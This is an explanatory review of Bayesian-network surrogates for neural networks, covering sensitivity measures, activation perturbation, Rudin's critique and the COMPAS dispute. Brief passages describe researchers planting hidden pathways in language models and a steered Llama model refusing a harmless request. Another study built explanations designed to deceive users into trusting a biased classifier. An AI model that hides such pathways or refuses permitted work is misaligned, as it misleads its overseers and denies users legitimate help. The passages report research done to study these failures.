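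*Local Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Multiple Simultaneous Parameter Shifts* (Bolt and Renooij, 2014) extends the slope to simultaneous changes in several entries. The steepest joint slope is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. On the chain, the individual slopes lie between 0.28 and 0.52, and the joint slope is 1.0. If the entries have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, multiplying by the joint slope gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the query's error. This is less than half the shift that occurs when all the errors point the same way, because independent errors partly cancel.

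Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, propose replacing the slopes with Sobol indices. They treat each uncertain entry as a random quantity and compute two shares of the query's variance. The variance component is the share due to varying that entry alone, and the total index also includes its interactions with other entries. In their introductory example, a disease depends on two medical tests. The slopes for the tests are only 0.015 and 0.060, but raising both probabilities of a positive test together makes the disease much more likely.

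Their main example is a network of 15 variables built from 30,985 responses to a European survey about COVID-19. They varied 55 entries in its probability tables and computed the probability that a respondent expects serious economic consequences for their country. The entry with the second-largest slope, 0.168, ranked 31st by total index, with a share of about 0.0001. For another query, about people who got their information from the radio, an entry with a slope of 0.161 had indices below 0.0015.

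Interactions can't explain reversals this large. Without evidence, the query is linear in each entry separately. If the entries vary independently around their original values and all have the same variance, as Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli specify, then

variance component = slope² × variance of the entry / variance of the query.

Ranking by variance component must therefore give the same order as ranking by slope. Interactions affect only the total index, adding less than 0.04 for each of the top 20 entries. The paper also gives its top entry a slope of 0.207 in the text but 0.0013 in the table. The published reversals may therefore come from an error or an unstated difference in the calculation.

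A simpler reason the ranking can change is that some entries are more uncertain than others, as they always are in tables estimated from counts. Suppose the analyst fills the stop-sign chain's tables from 1,000 images.

| Entry | Slope | Images in its row | Share of the query's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = high | 0.49 | 1,000 | 23% |
| B = high, given A = high | 0.28 | 400 | 7% |
| B = high, given A = low | 0.42 | 600 | 19% |
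| Y = stop, given B = high | 0.48 | 480 | 31% |
| Y = stop, given B = low | 0.52 | 520 | 19% |

The last entry has the largest slope but contributes only 19% of the variance. The entry above it contributes 31%, because its probability of 0.8 is harder to estimate than the last entry's 0.1. An analyst deciding where to collect more data should use these shares of the variance. The slopes show what would happen if an entry changed by a given amount.

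Together, the five errors give the query a standard error of 0.016, the same as the analyst would get by counting "stop" labels directly. On this chain, errors in the tables don't accumulate for a query without evidence, because every table comes from the same images.

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli's method allows only one uncertain entry per row, since the entries of a row must add up to one and so can't vary independently. This is a serious restriction for features with ten intervals. Van der Gaag and colleagues recommend uncertainty analysis, a more flexible approach that draws new values for all the entries at random, recomputes the query and repeats this many times. For a surrogate, the natural version is to resample the training images with replacement, refill every table and recompute the ranking. If feature A comes first in 95 of 100 samples, random variation in the counts is unlikely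 to explain its position. A missing arrow could still explain it, because every sample uses the same graph.

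## Whether perturbing the surrogate corresponds to anything in the network

An engineer has to know what the ranking of features measures, even if the tables are exactly right and the ranking stays the same under resampling. Algorithm 1 moves one feature of an image into a neighbouring interval and records how much the surrogate's probability for the image changes. The neural network computes probabilities for labels, not images, so it isn't obvious what this change corresponds to in the network.

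### What the interval shift measures

Alshareef and colleagues don't work this out, but it takes only a few lines. Let f be the feature, k its interval before the move and k′ its interval after it. Let r stand for the intervals of all the other features, which stay the same. Then

P(f = k, r) = P(r) × P(f = k | r)

P(f = k′, r) = P(r) × P(f = k′ | r).

Dividing the second line by the first cancels P(r):

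(probability after the move) / (probability before it) = P(f = k′ | r) / P(f = k | r).

The move therefore compares how common the two intervals are among images that match on every other feature. In the stop-sign chain, the probability that A and B are both high is 0.36, and moving A to low gives 0.12, a third as much. Among images with a high B, A is high in 75% and low in 25%, the same ratio.

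This ratio measures how unusual the new combination is. It does not involve the label or what the network would do if the feature really changed. In the invented example below, an image has a probability of 0.001 in the surrogate, and the engineer changes two of its features in turn.

| Feature moved | Old interval, given the rest | New interval, given the rest | Image's probability after the move | Network's label if the feature really changed |
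|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00093 | changes to "other" |
| E | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | stays "stop" |

If the distance is the sum of absolute changes, this image adds about 15 times as much to E's score as to D's, although only D affects the decision.

A change that makes an image more unusual can also influence the network's output. Images of different classes often form separate clusters along a feature, with few images in the gap between them, so moving an image into the gap makes it less probable and also brings it closer to a change of label. But images are just as rare in the intervals beyond the outermost clusters, so moving an image there gives the same ratio, even though it may only make the network more confident.

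A feature's position in the graph also affects its score. Moving a feature changes the image's probability only through the entry from the feature's own table and the entries from its children's tables. In a surrogate with three features in each of three layers, four entries change for a feature in the first or second layer, but only one changes for a feature in the third, which has no children. The features closest to the output may therefore get lower scores for reasons unrelated to the neural network. In Alshareef's nine-feature surrogate of the MNIST classifier, the three third-layer features have the lowest weights by the sum of absolute changes. But when she counted changed labels for the same classifier, a third-layer feature ranked first. Her CIFAR-10 surrogate doesn't show this pattern, so the number of children is at most part of the explanation.

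### Zeros that come from the graph

Alshareef and colleagues moved each of six features in turn, refilled the tables, and measured the mean squared difference between the old and new tables. Moving a first-layer feature changed nothing in the third layer's tables. The results below are in thousandths, with a row for each perturbed feature and a column for each feature whose table they compared.

| | (1,0) | (1,1) | (2,0) | (2,1) | (3,0) | (3,1) |
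|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 3.0 | 0 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 0 | 0 |
| (2,0) | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 11.3 | 8.1 |
| (2,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| (3,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.9 | 0 |
| (3,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.1 |

Anyone could have predicted all 22 zeros from the graph before running the experiment, including the zeros from the first layer to the third that the 2022 paper calls "surprising". Perturbing a feature can change only that feature's own table and the tables of its children. The surrogate has six features and eight arrows, which account for the 14 nonzero entries.

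Eighteen of the zeros also happen to be correct for the neural network. Changing a later layer cannot affect an earlier one, and moving an activation along one principal component leaves the layer's other components unchanged. The four zeros from the first layer to the third are wrong for the network, because changing the first layer changes the second, which changes the third. Alshareef's thesis attributes the zeros to the network's layered structure, but that structure only means that the first layer's influence has to pass through the second.

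Even in the surrogate, A affects the label. In the stop-sign chain, setting A to high instead of low raises the probability of "stop" from 0.24 to 0.73. If we instead swap high and low A in the data and refill the tables, the label's table still contains 0.8 and 0.1, because A is not in it. This method misses the effect because it keeps B at its recorded value in every image, so B cannot respond to A.

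Missing arrows also explain a zero effect that looks more important. Moving a feature of the second chosen layer changed no predicted labels, and the surrogate's accuracy stayed at 73.9%. Only the deepest layer's features had arrows to the label, so the prediction depended only on those features' intervals, which Alshareef had not altered.

Alshareef notes that this result is consistent with the pairwise table. Both follow from how she drew the arrows, so they had to agree, and neither supports the other. In the neural network, the second chosen layer feeds every later layer. Forcing one of its features to a new value would change the third chosen layer and, unless the later layers are insensitive to that feature, some labels too. She didn't run this test, so we don't know how many labels would change.

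### Combinations that the network cannot produce

Holding later features fixed also creates combinations that no run of the network could produce. Suppose that B, in a later layer, always falls in the same interval as A. If Algorithm 1 moves A and leaves B alone, the probability falls to zero, the largest relative fall possible, so A gets a high score from a state that the network never enters. In the network, B would move with A, and the resulting combination might be ordinary.

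Impossible combinations can also occur within a single layer. Grant and Han prove this for interventions that replace one coordinate of an activation with its value from another input. In their simplest case, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one activation is at (r, 0) and another is at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the centre. They show that, with enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

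The surrogate treats a layer's features as independent once the parents' intervals are fixed, so it in effect assumes a box. It can therefore give a positive probability to a combination that never occurs, as in the example with B₁ and B₂.

### Changes inside an interval

The surrogate can also miss changes that affect the network's output. Suppose the network's probability of "stop" is 1/(1 + e^(−4(x − 7))), where x is a feature that the analyst has cut at 5.

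| Change in x | Change in the surrogate's interval | Change in the network's P(stop) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 to 5.1 | low to high | 0.0003 |
| 6 to 8 | none | 0.96 |

The network's label flips at x = 7, in the middle of an interval, so the surrogate does not respond to the change that flips the label, although it does respond to the one that leaves the label the same.

Language models often respond unevenly to changes in their activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space in which small changes have almost no effect on the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes sharply. These boundaries emerge during training and become sharper with more training and larger model size. A straight path between the activations of two prompts usually crosses only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of units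 switch on or off along the way.

If image classifiers have similar regions, an analyst should divide each feature into intervals at the values where the network's output changes. Intervals with equal widths or equal numbers of images don't depend on the output. Finding better cut points would require running the network on altered activations, and the right cut point for one feature may depend on the values of the others.

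### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An interval shift often produces a combination that is rare or absent in the training data, so the result depends on how well the surrogate describes the network in unfamiliar conditions. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this question by simplifying part of a language model and comparing the simplified version with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

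Two-layer models were trained on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models were perfect on bracket patterns they had seen in training and nearly perfect on new patterns. On sequences with deeper nesting than in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

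The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention. An attention layer compares a vector for the current token, the query, with a vector for each earlier token, the key, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

- keeping only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most
- replacing each key and query with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres
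- giving all the weight to the single best match.

The first two resemble the way Berthier and colleagues extract hidden features and divide them into intervals.

With only four directions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of familiar patterns. On new patterns it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. Clustering had the same weakness. Giving all the weight to the best match reproduced the original's behavior well on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate. An engineer who relied on either of the first two simplifications would have underestimated how well the network handles new inputs, and one who relied on the third would have overestimated it.

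Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified keys and queries preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. That is enough for familiar sequences, but the original model uses finer details on harder ones. A direction with little variance in the training data can therefore be essential on other data.

They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) at a time. Agreement with the original model was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although more deeply nested Java caused no visible drop. Simplifying a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text had the largest effect. When the next character belonged to a repeated word, agreement fell to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the unfamiliar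 languages.

These results concern predictions, but they also bear on sensitivities, because two models that agree on a familiar input and disagree on an unfamiliar one must have responded differently to the change between the two inputs. The experiments used small models and simplified only one component. A Bayesian-network surrogate replaces the whole network, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

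### How language models respond to altered activations

Work on larger language models suggests that what a simplification discards may matter. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment by Gurnee, who replaced a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. This changed the next-token probabilities more than replacing the activations with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect on the output.

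The errors are also far from random. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly have large errors on the same text as smaller ones.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. In another experiment described in the 2024 paper on synthetic activations, Lindsey found that removing a sparse-autoencoder feature harmed a model significantly more than doubling it, although both changes move the activation the same distance in opposite directions. Algorithm 1 chooses at random between the lower and the higher neighbour, so its scores would average over such differences even if they did measure effects on the network.

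Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether language models treat some directions differently from others, including the principal components that surrogates often use. They rotated activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing their length, and measured how far they had to rotate them before activations near the end of the model changed by more than a set amount. They then repeated this with mixtures of two directions.

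An exponent, p, summarises each pair of directions. If p is 2, an even mixture needs the same rotation as either direction alone, after allowing for any difference in their sensitivities. If p is greater than 2, the mixture needs more rotation, which suggests that the model responds to the two directions as separate quantities.

| Kind of direction, in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 |
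| Features of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen to have a large effect | 2.21 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The principal components behaved like random directions. They can still affect the output, but the model doesn't seem to treat them as distinct quantities, so "the network relies on component 1" may be the wrong kind of claim. But the difference is modest. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula with p = 2.42 implies that an even mixture needs a perturbation only about 6% larger than either direction needs alone. The result comes from language models given very short prompts, and nobody has shown that it holds for image classifiers.

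*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared natural activations with artificial ones that had the same averages and covariances. Principal component analysis uses only these statistics, so it couldn't distinguish the two groups, but the models' layers changed them differently. Natural activations usually became somewhat longer as they passed through a layer, whereas the artificial ones shrank at many layers.

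A simple threshold on this growth separated natural from artificial activations well. At the best layer, the AUROC was between 0.965 and 0.997, depending on the model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen artificial one, so 0.5 is chance.

After passing through more layers, the artificial activations began to behave more like natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move an unusual activation back towards the natural regions. A perturbation in a suitable direction can instead move the activation into a different region. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving a single token's activation into the region associated with refusals made the model refuse a harmless request.

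An engineer who perturbs a feature in a real network may see almost no effect or a complete change of behaviour. Algorithm 1 can't distinguish these outcomes because it keeps every later feature at its old value, so the surrogate can neither correct the change nor pass it on.

### Unusual does not mean unreliable

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether unusualness shows which perturbations to distrust. They took four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters and added hidden pathways to each. These pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could determine whether an intervention had produced the expected answer only because of the hidden pathways. They ran 1,405,500 interventions.

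They then checked whether successful interventions that depended on a hidden pathway were further from natural activations than other successful interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than chance, because the interventions that depended on a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations. On the other task, subject-verb agreement, neither measure had an AUROC above 0.62.

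These measures cover only the layer where the intervention takes place, whereas a surrogate's probability covers several. A measure of how unusual the later layers' activations were did better in many cases, but its AUROC varied from 0.94 in one setting to 0.35 in another.

The most successful method was to rerun the network with each later unit restricted to its natural range and measure how much of the decision remained. For pathways that pushed individual units outside their range, its AUROC was 0.82 or higher. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The method also requires access to the original network, so it can't be carried out with the surrogate alone.

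Liu and Chen planted the pathways themselves, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on the agreement task, but only when the researchers barred the interventions from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

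### Detecting unusual inputs

Defenders of the surrogate can reply that an input's unusualness is worth measuring even if it doesn't predict how the classifier will respond. Alshareef and colleagues propose comparing an input's probability with the normal range to judge whether the input poses a safety risk. A monitor in a car only has to detect that an image is strange, so that the car can slow down or rely on another sensor.

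This is a good argument for computing the surrogate's probabilities on real inputs, but not for ranking the features, which a monitor doesn't need to do. The results for Carlini and Wagner's attacks suggest that the monitor would also miss some attacks, because an adversarial image can have ordinary feature values.

Once the monitor has flagged an image, the interval shift can help identify which feature is out of place. Suppose the image's probability is one in ten million. Moving feature B to the next interval makes the image 400 times as probable, while moving any other feature makes it at most three times as probable. B is the feature that doesn't fit with the rest, and the engineer can look for a cause, such as dirt on the lens. If two features are out of place together, moving either one alone may not raise the probability much, so pairs are worth trying too.

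## The case against surrogates in high-stakes decisions, and where they have misled

Most of the problems so far arise because the surrogate and the neural network are two different models. Cynthia Rudin's solution is to use a single model simple enough for people to read directly.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. Researchers commonly use "explanation" to mean a surrogate for the black box. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful one would equal the original and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which.

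Her next objection, which matters more for sensitivities, is that even an explanation that makes nearly the same predictions as the black box may use completely different features. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a second model could predict the first one's outputs fairly well from race. The second model would then suggest that the first predicts an arrest because the person is black, although the first never uses race. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

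An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin's example is a heat map of the pixels an image classifier relies on. The map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so it doesn't explain why the classifier chose either label. A surrogate also gives the engineer a second model to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

Rudin would use interpretable models instead, meaning models whose form is restricted so that people can follow them or so that they respect known facts about the subject. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

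1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. On that data, they are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that comes with a questionnaire of more than 130 items. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always has to be traded for interpretability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team could read the models, which helped them find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

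Cynthia Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, because a description can be incomplete without being false. "Raising feature A increases the log-odds of 'stop' by between 1.0 and 2.0" may be true of a network with a million parameters. Her argument holds against a surrogate presented as a copy of the network, but it doesn't rule out a limited statement with a margin of error.

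Agreement of 90% can also be more useful than it sounds if the analyst knows where the disagreements are. In an invented example, a surrogate agrees with a road-sign classifier on 99% of images taken in clear weather and 9% of those taken in fog. If a tenth of the images show fog, the overall agreement is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 90%. An engineer who has measured both figures can use the surrogate's predictions in clear weather and ignore them in fog. This helps only with predictions, and answering the objection about features still requires perturbing the network.

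Rudin's assumption that a good enough explanation could replace the original model also fails for the surrogates of Berthier and colleagues. Alshareef's best surrogate was within 0.11 percentage points of its network's accuracy, but it takes its inputs from the network's own layers. Using it would still require running the network, at least up to the deepest layer it draws a feature from.

Other critics reply that interpretable models aren't available for every task. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that such models can't solve many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin allows that some high-stakes task might need a black box but says she has never come across such a task. Her experience is mainly in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, where the data often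 have columns with clear meanings. She acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She still thinks researchers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

In medicine, *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* sides with Rudin and calls the superior performance of black boxes a myth that helps sell explanation tools. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, take a position in between. They point out that many models often predict almost equally well, so a developer can choose a simple one without losing much accuracy. Where a transparent model isn't feasible, they consider explanations particularly important, but warn that they can be misleading,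 unstable or open to manipulation.

*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and argues that even models with this label need explaining. For example, Rudin's four rules predict no arrest for a 30-year-old man with one prior offence, but he has to check three rules to find out why. The shortest sufficient reason is that he is over 23 and has at most three prior offences. His sex makes no difference, although the first rule mentions it. Working this out is easy for four rules but would be much harder for a tree with hundreds of branches.

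One of Rudin's own examples supports a limited use of explanations. A neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model". An explanation can therefore expose a fault even if it is too inaccurate to show that a model has none. The engineer can check the original network for a fault that the explanation suggests, but has nothing specific to check when the explanation shows no fault.

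Rudin's case is therefore strong for bail decisions, where four rules do as well as a commercial product, but less strong for a car's camera. Her weaker proposal would still be useful for the camera, because the engineer would learn how much accuracy the car would lose by using a model that people can read.

### Published conclusions: the COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over a surrogate concerns the fairness of the model it approximates, COMPAS, which isn't a neural network. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime, and US courts use it in bail and parole decisions. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret.

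In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated whether the COMPAS score treats black and white defendants differently. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, a model in which the log-odds of an outcome are a weighted sum of the inputs. The outcome was whether COMPAS had rated a defendant medium or high risk. The inputs were race, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, whether the defendant reoffended within two years, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45).

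In the model fitted to 6,172 defendants, the coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 1.61. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend, the predicted chance of a higher rating is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. This relative increase matches ProPublica's finding that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, but the percentage depends on the starting chance. If that chance is 50%, the same coefficient raises it to 62%, a relative increase of only 23%.

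Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the regression doesn't show that COMPAS depends on race. They first tried to work out how COMPAS uses age, assuming that the raw score is a sum of separate terms and that only age and age at first arrest can lower it. The lowest score at each age should then belong to people with no criminal history and show the effect of age alone. According to Northpointe's practitioner guide, this effect is a straight line, but the lowest scores lie on a curve that is much steeper for young people.

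For the violent-crime score, the curve falls by about 1.0 between the ages of 18 and 25, almost as much as it falls between 25 and 45 (1.1). ProPublica's regression treats everyone under 25 alike, and the black defendants in the data tended to be younger than the white ones. Suppose that, among defendants under 25, all the black defendants were 20 and all the white ones were 23. On the curve, that age difference alone would make the black defendants' scores 0.44 higher, and it would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

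People can misread even a published model. An earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), said that ProPublica had treated the effect of age as linear. The 2020 version correctly describes the three age bands.

Rudin and colleagues also subtracted the age curve from the scores and predicted the remainder with and without race as an input. For the general score, adding race to a linear model reduced the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562. The reductions were similarly small for three other methods and for the violent-crime score. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

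This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small reduction in error is compatible with a sizeable effect. If about half of the defendants are black, a rough calculation gives

difference between the groups ≈ √((0.573² − 0.562²) / 0.25) ≈ 0.22.

On the reconstructed curve for the general score, 0.22 is the effect of being about four years younger. Race also reduced the error in all eight comparisons. So the comparison doesn't show that the remaining racial difference is negligible. These results don't show that COMPAS uses race either, because race may stand in for inputs that Rudin and colleagues lacked, including all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use.

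Rudin, Wang and Coker's reconstruction of COMPAS is itself a surrogate, and they acknowledge that nobody outside Northpointe can verify it. Their *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes Northpointe's reply that they had mistaken an informal description for a complete technical one. They take this reply as a sign that COMPAS may indeed transform age in a non-linear way. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the questionnaire's 137 items assess a defendant's needs and don't affect the risk score.

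ProPublica also had evidence that doesn't depend on a surrogate, because it compares COMPAS's actual scores with whether defendants later reoffended. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Rudin and colleagues object that these figures don't account for age or criminal history, and that a model using age alone would be just as unfair by this measure. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, concludes that the finding of bias resulted from faulty statistics.

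So the error rates are facts about the score's outputs, although people disagree about whether they make the score unfair. No one has proven whether COMPAS itself gives weight to race. Rudin and colleagues say they could find the flaws in the regression only because ProPublica had published its data and code. They also say that by 2020 Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

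Fisher, Rudin and Dominici avoided relying on a single surrogate. They looked among all the models of a given kind that approximate COMPAS well for the ones that depend most and least on race. An analyst could do something similar for a neural network by building many Bayesian networks with different features and intervals, keeping those that fit about equally well, and reporting the range of each sensitivity.

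### Published conclusions about neural networks

A more recent dispute concerns CLIP, a neural network that measures how well a caption matches an image. Grad-ECLIP, a method presented in 2024, scores how much each part of the image or caption contributes to the match. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) objects that these scores explain a different model. Before computing them, Grad-ECLIP merges the attention heads within each of CLIP's last eight text layers, and within its last image layer, into a single head. It then presents the results as explanations of the original CLIP.

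Merging attention heads can change how a layer mixes information, as an invented layer with two heads and two tokens shows. The first head gives the tokens matching scores of 4 and 0, so it puts 98% of its weight on the first token. The second head does the reverse. A merged head adds the two heads' scores before converting them into weights, so the tokens tie at 4 and get 50% each. It therefore mixes equally the information from the two tokens that the original layer kept largely separate.

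Cui and Fan report that Grad-ECLIP's explanations don't match CLIP's actual performance. The two are not neutral, since reviewers had repeatedly asked them to compare their own work with Grad-ECLIP, and they say its popularity hurt that work's reception. But anyone can check the central point, the merging of the heads, from the description of the method.

Researchers have also disputed conclusions based on neuron coverage and similar measures. Testers use these single numbers much like surrogate models, as simple stand-ins for how thoroughly they have tested a network. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that these measures divide up, while natural images are sparse in it. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find some whether or not it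 raises coverage. They suggest that earlier papers credited high coverage with discoveries that came from the search. They also found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural images.

Later comparisons partly support them. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluated several of these measures and found that many are insensitive to how varied a set of tests is and how well it detects defects. Yan (2020) is more positive, finding that structural and non-structural measures complement each other and have practical uses.

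Alshareef and colleagues rely on Li's result, yet they support their claim that Bayesian-network coverage finds faults by counting the adversarial examples that the test generator produced. Li and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence. A better test would check whether sets of natural images with higher Bayesian-network coverage reveal more of the neural network's mistakes.

### Laboratory demonstrations

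The clearest evidence that a surrogate can mislead people comes from *How do I fool you?*, a study of bail decisions by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019). They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

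Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. It was 83% accurate on real court data. They also built three explanations of it, each of which matched the classifier's answers on at least 97% of test cases. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

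| What the student saw | Agreement with the classifier | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanation that agreed most closely with the classifier won little trust and the other two won a lot, so the students were responding to the listed features, not to small differences in fidelity. Each group had only about ten people, but if 9.1% means one student in eleven and 70% means seven in ten, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

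The researchers had told the students that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but the warning made little difference. Letting people explore the classifier's behavior themselves may work better. When six other students could explore how it treated defendants of different races and genders, only one trusted it. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that an engineer should be able to choose which features to perturb, rather than just receive a finished ranking.

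The "black box" in this study was a readable set of rules, so the researchers knew exactly how it differed from each explanation. They also designed the explanations to mislead. The experiment therefore shows that a high-fidelity explanation can still deceive users, but it doesn't measure how often an honest analyst would mislead them by accident.

Bayesian networks have raised similar concerns in safety engineering, where developers write a structured argument that a system is safe, and some researchers calculate a probability that its conclusion is true. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating this probability, including some that use Bayesian networks. They found that proponents usually supported a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, and they showed that the methods could also give implausible ones.

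A surrogate's sensitivities can be calculated correctly and still be wrong because the surrogate's structure is unsuitable. Suppose a model sets its confidence in "the car is safe" to the average of its confidence in ten supporting claims. Nine are at 0.99, and the tenth, that the brakes work, has been disproved and is at zero. The model's confidence that the car is safe is then 0.89. The arithmetic is correct, but averaging is the wrong way to combine claims that all have to be true.

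Formal proofs don't remove the problem, because researchers have found cases where a proof about an idealised network did not hold when a computer ran the network.

In the closest laboratory result for a Bayesian-network surrogate, from Alshareef's thesis, the surrogate lost far less accuracy under attack than the network it modeled. No user relied on that surrogate, so the result is evidence of a gap between the two models but not of harm.

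### Real decisions

The real decisions that went wrong in this literature did so because of the original models or their inputs, not because of surrogates. Rudin describes an air-quality model that rated the air as good during the California wildfires of 2018, when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin and colleagues report that a parole board turned down a prisoner whose COMPAS assessment contained an error. He couldn't get the decision changed because the formula was secret, so he couldn't show that the error had affected his score.

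In one California case, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a scoring system. The court released the man, and he killed a bystander before his trial. The system was simple and transparent, so an interpretable model doesn't protect against wrong inputs, though it does reduce the opportunities for error. If a clerk gets 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

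In none of these cases did a deployment decision go wrong because of a Bayesian-network surrogate of a neural network. This is only weak evidence that such surrogates are safe to rely on. Berthier, Alshareef and their colleagues tested theirs on small benchmark classifiers of digits, clothing and photographs, so few real decisions could have depended on one. Such a failure would also be hard to recognise. If an engineer tested the wrong features because of the surrogate's ranking and the car later misread a sign, investigators would find a fault in the classifier. They would trace the failure to the surrogate only if the engineer had recorded how the ranking shaped the tests.
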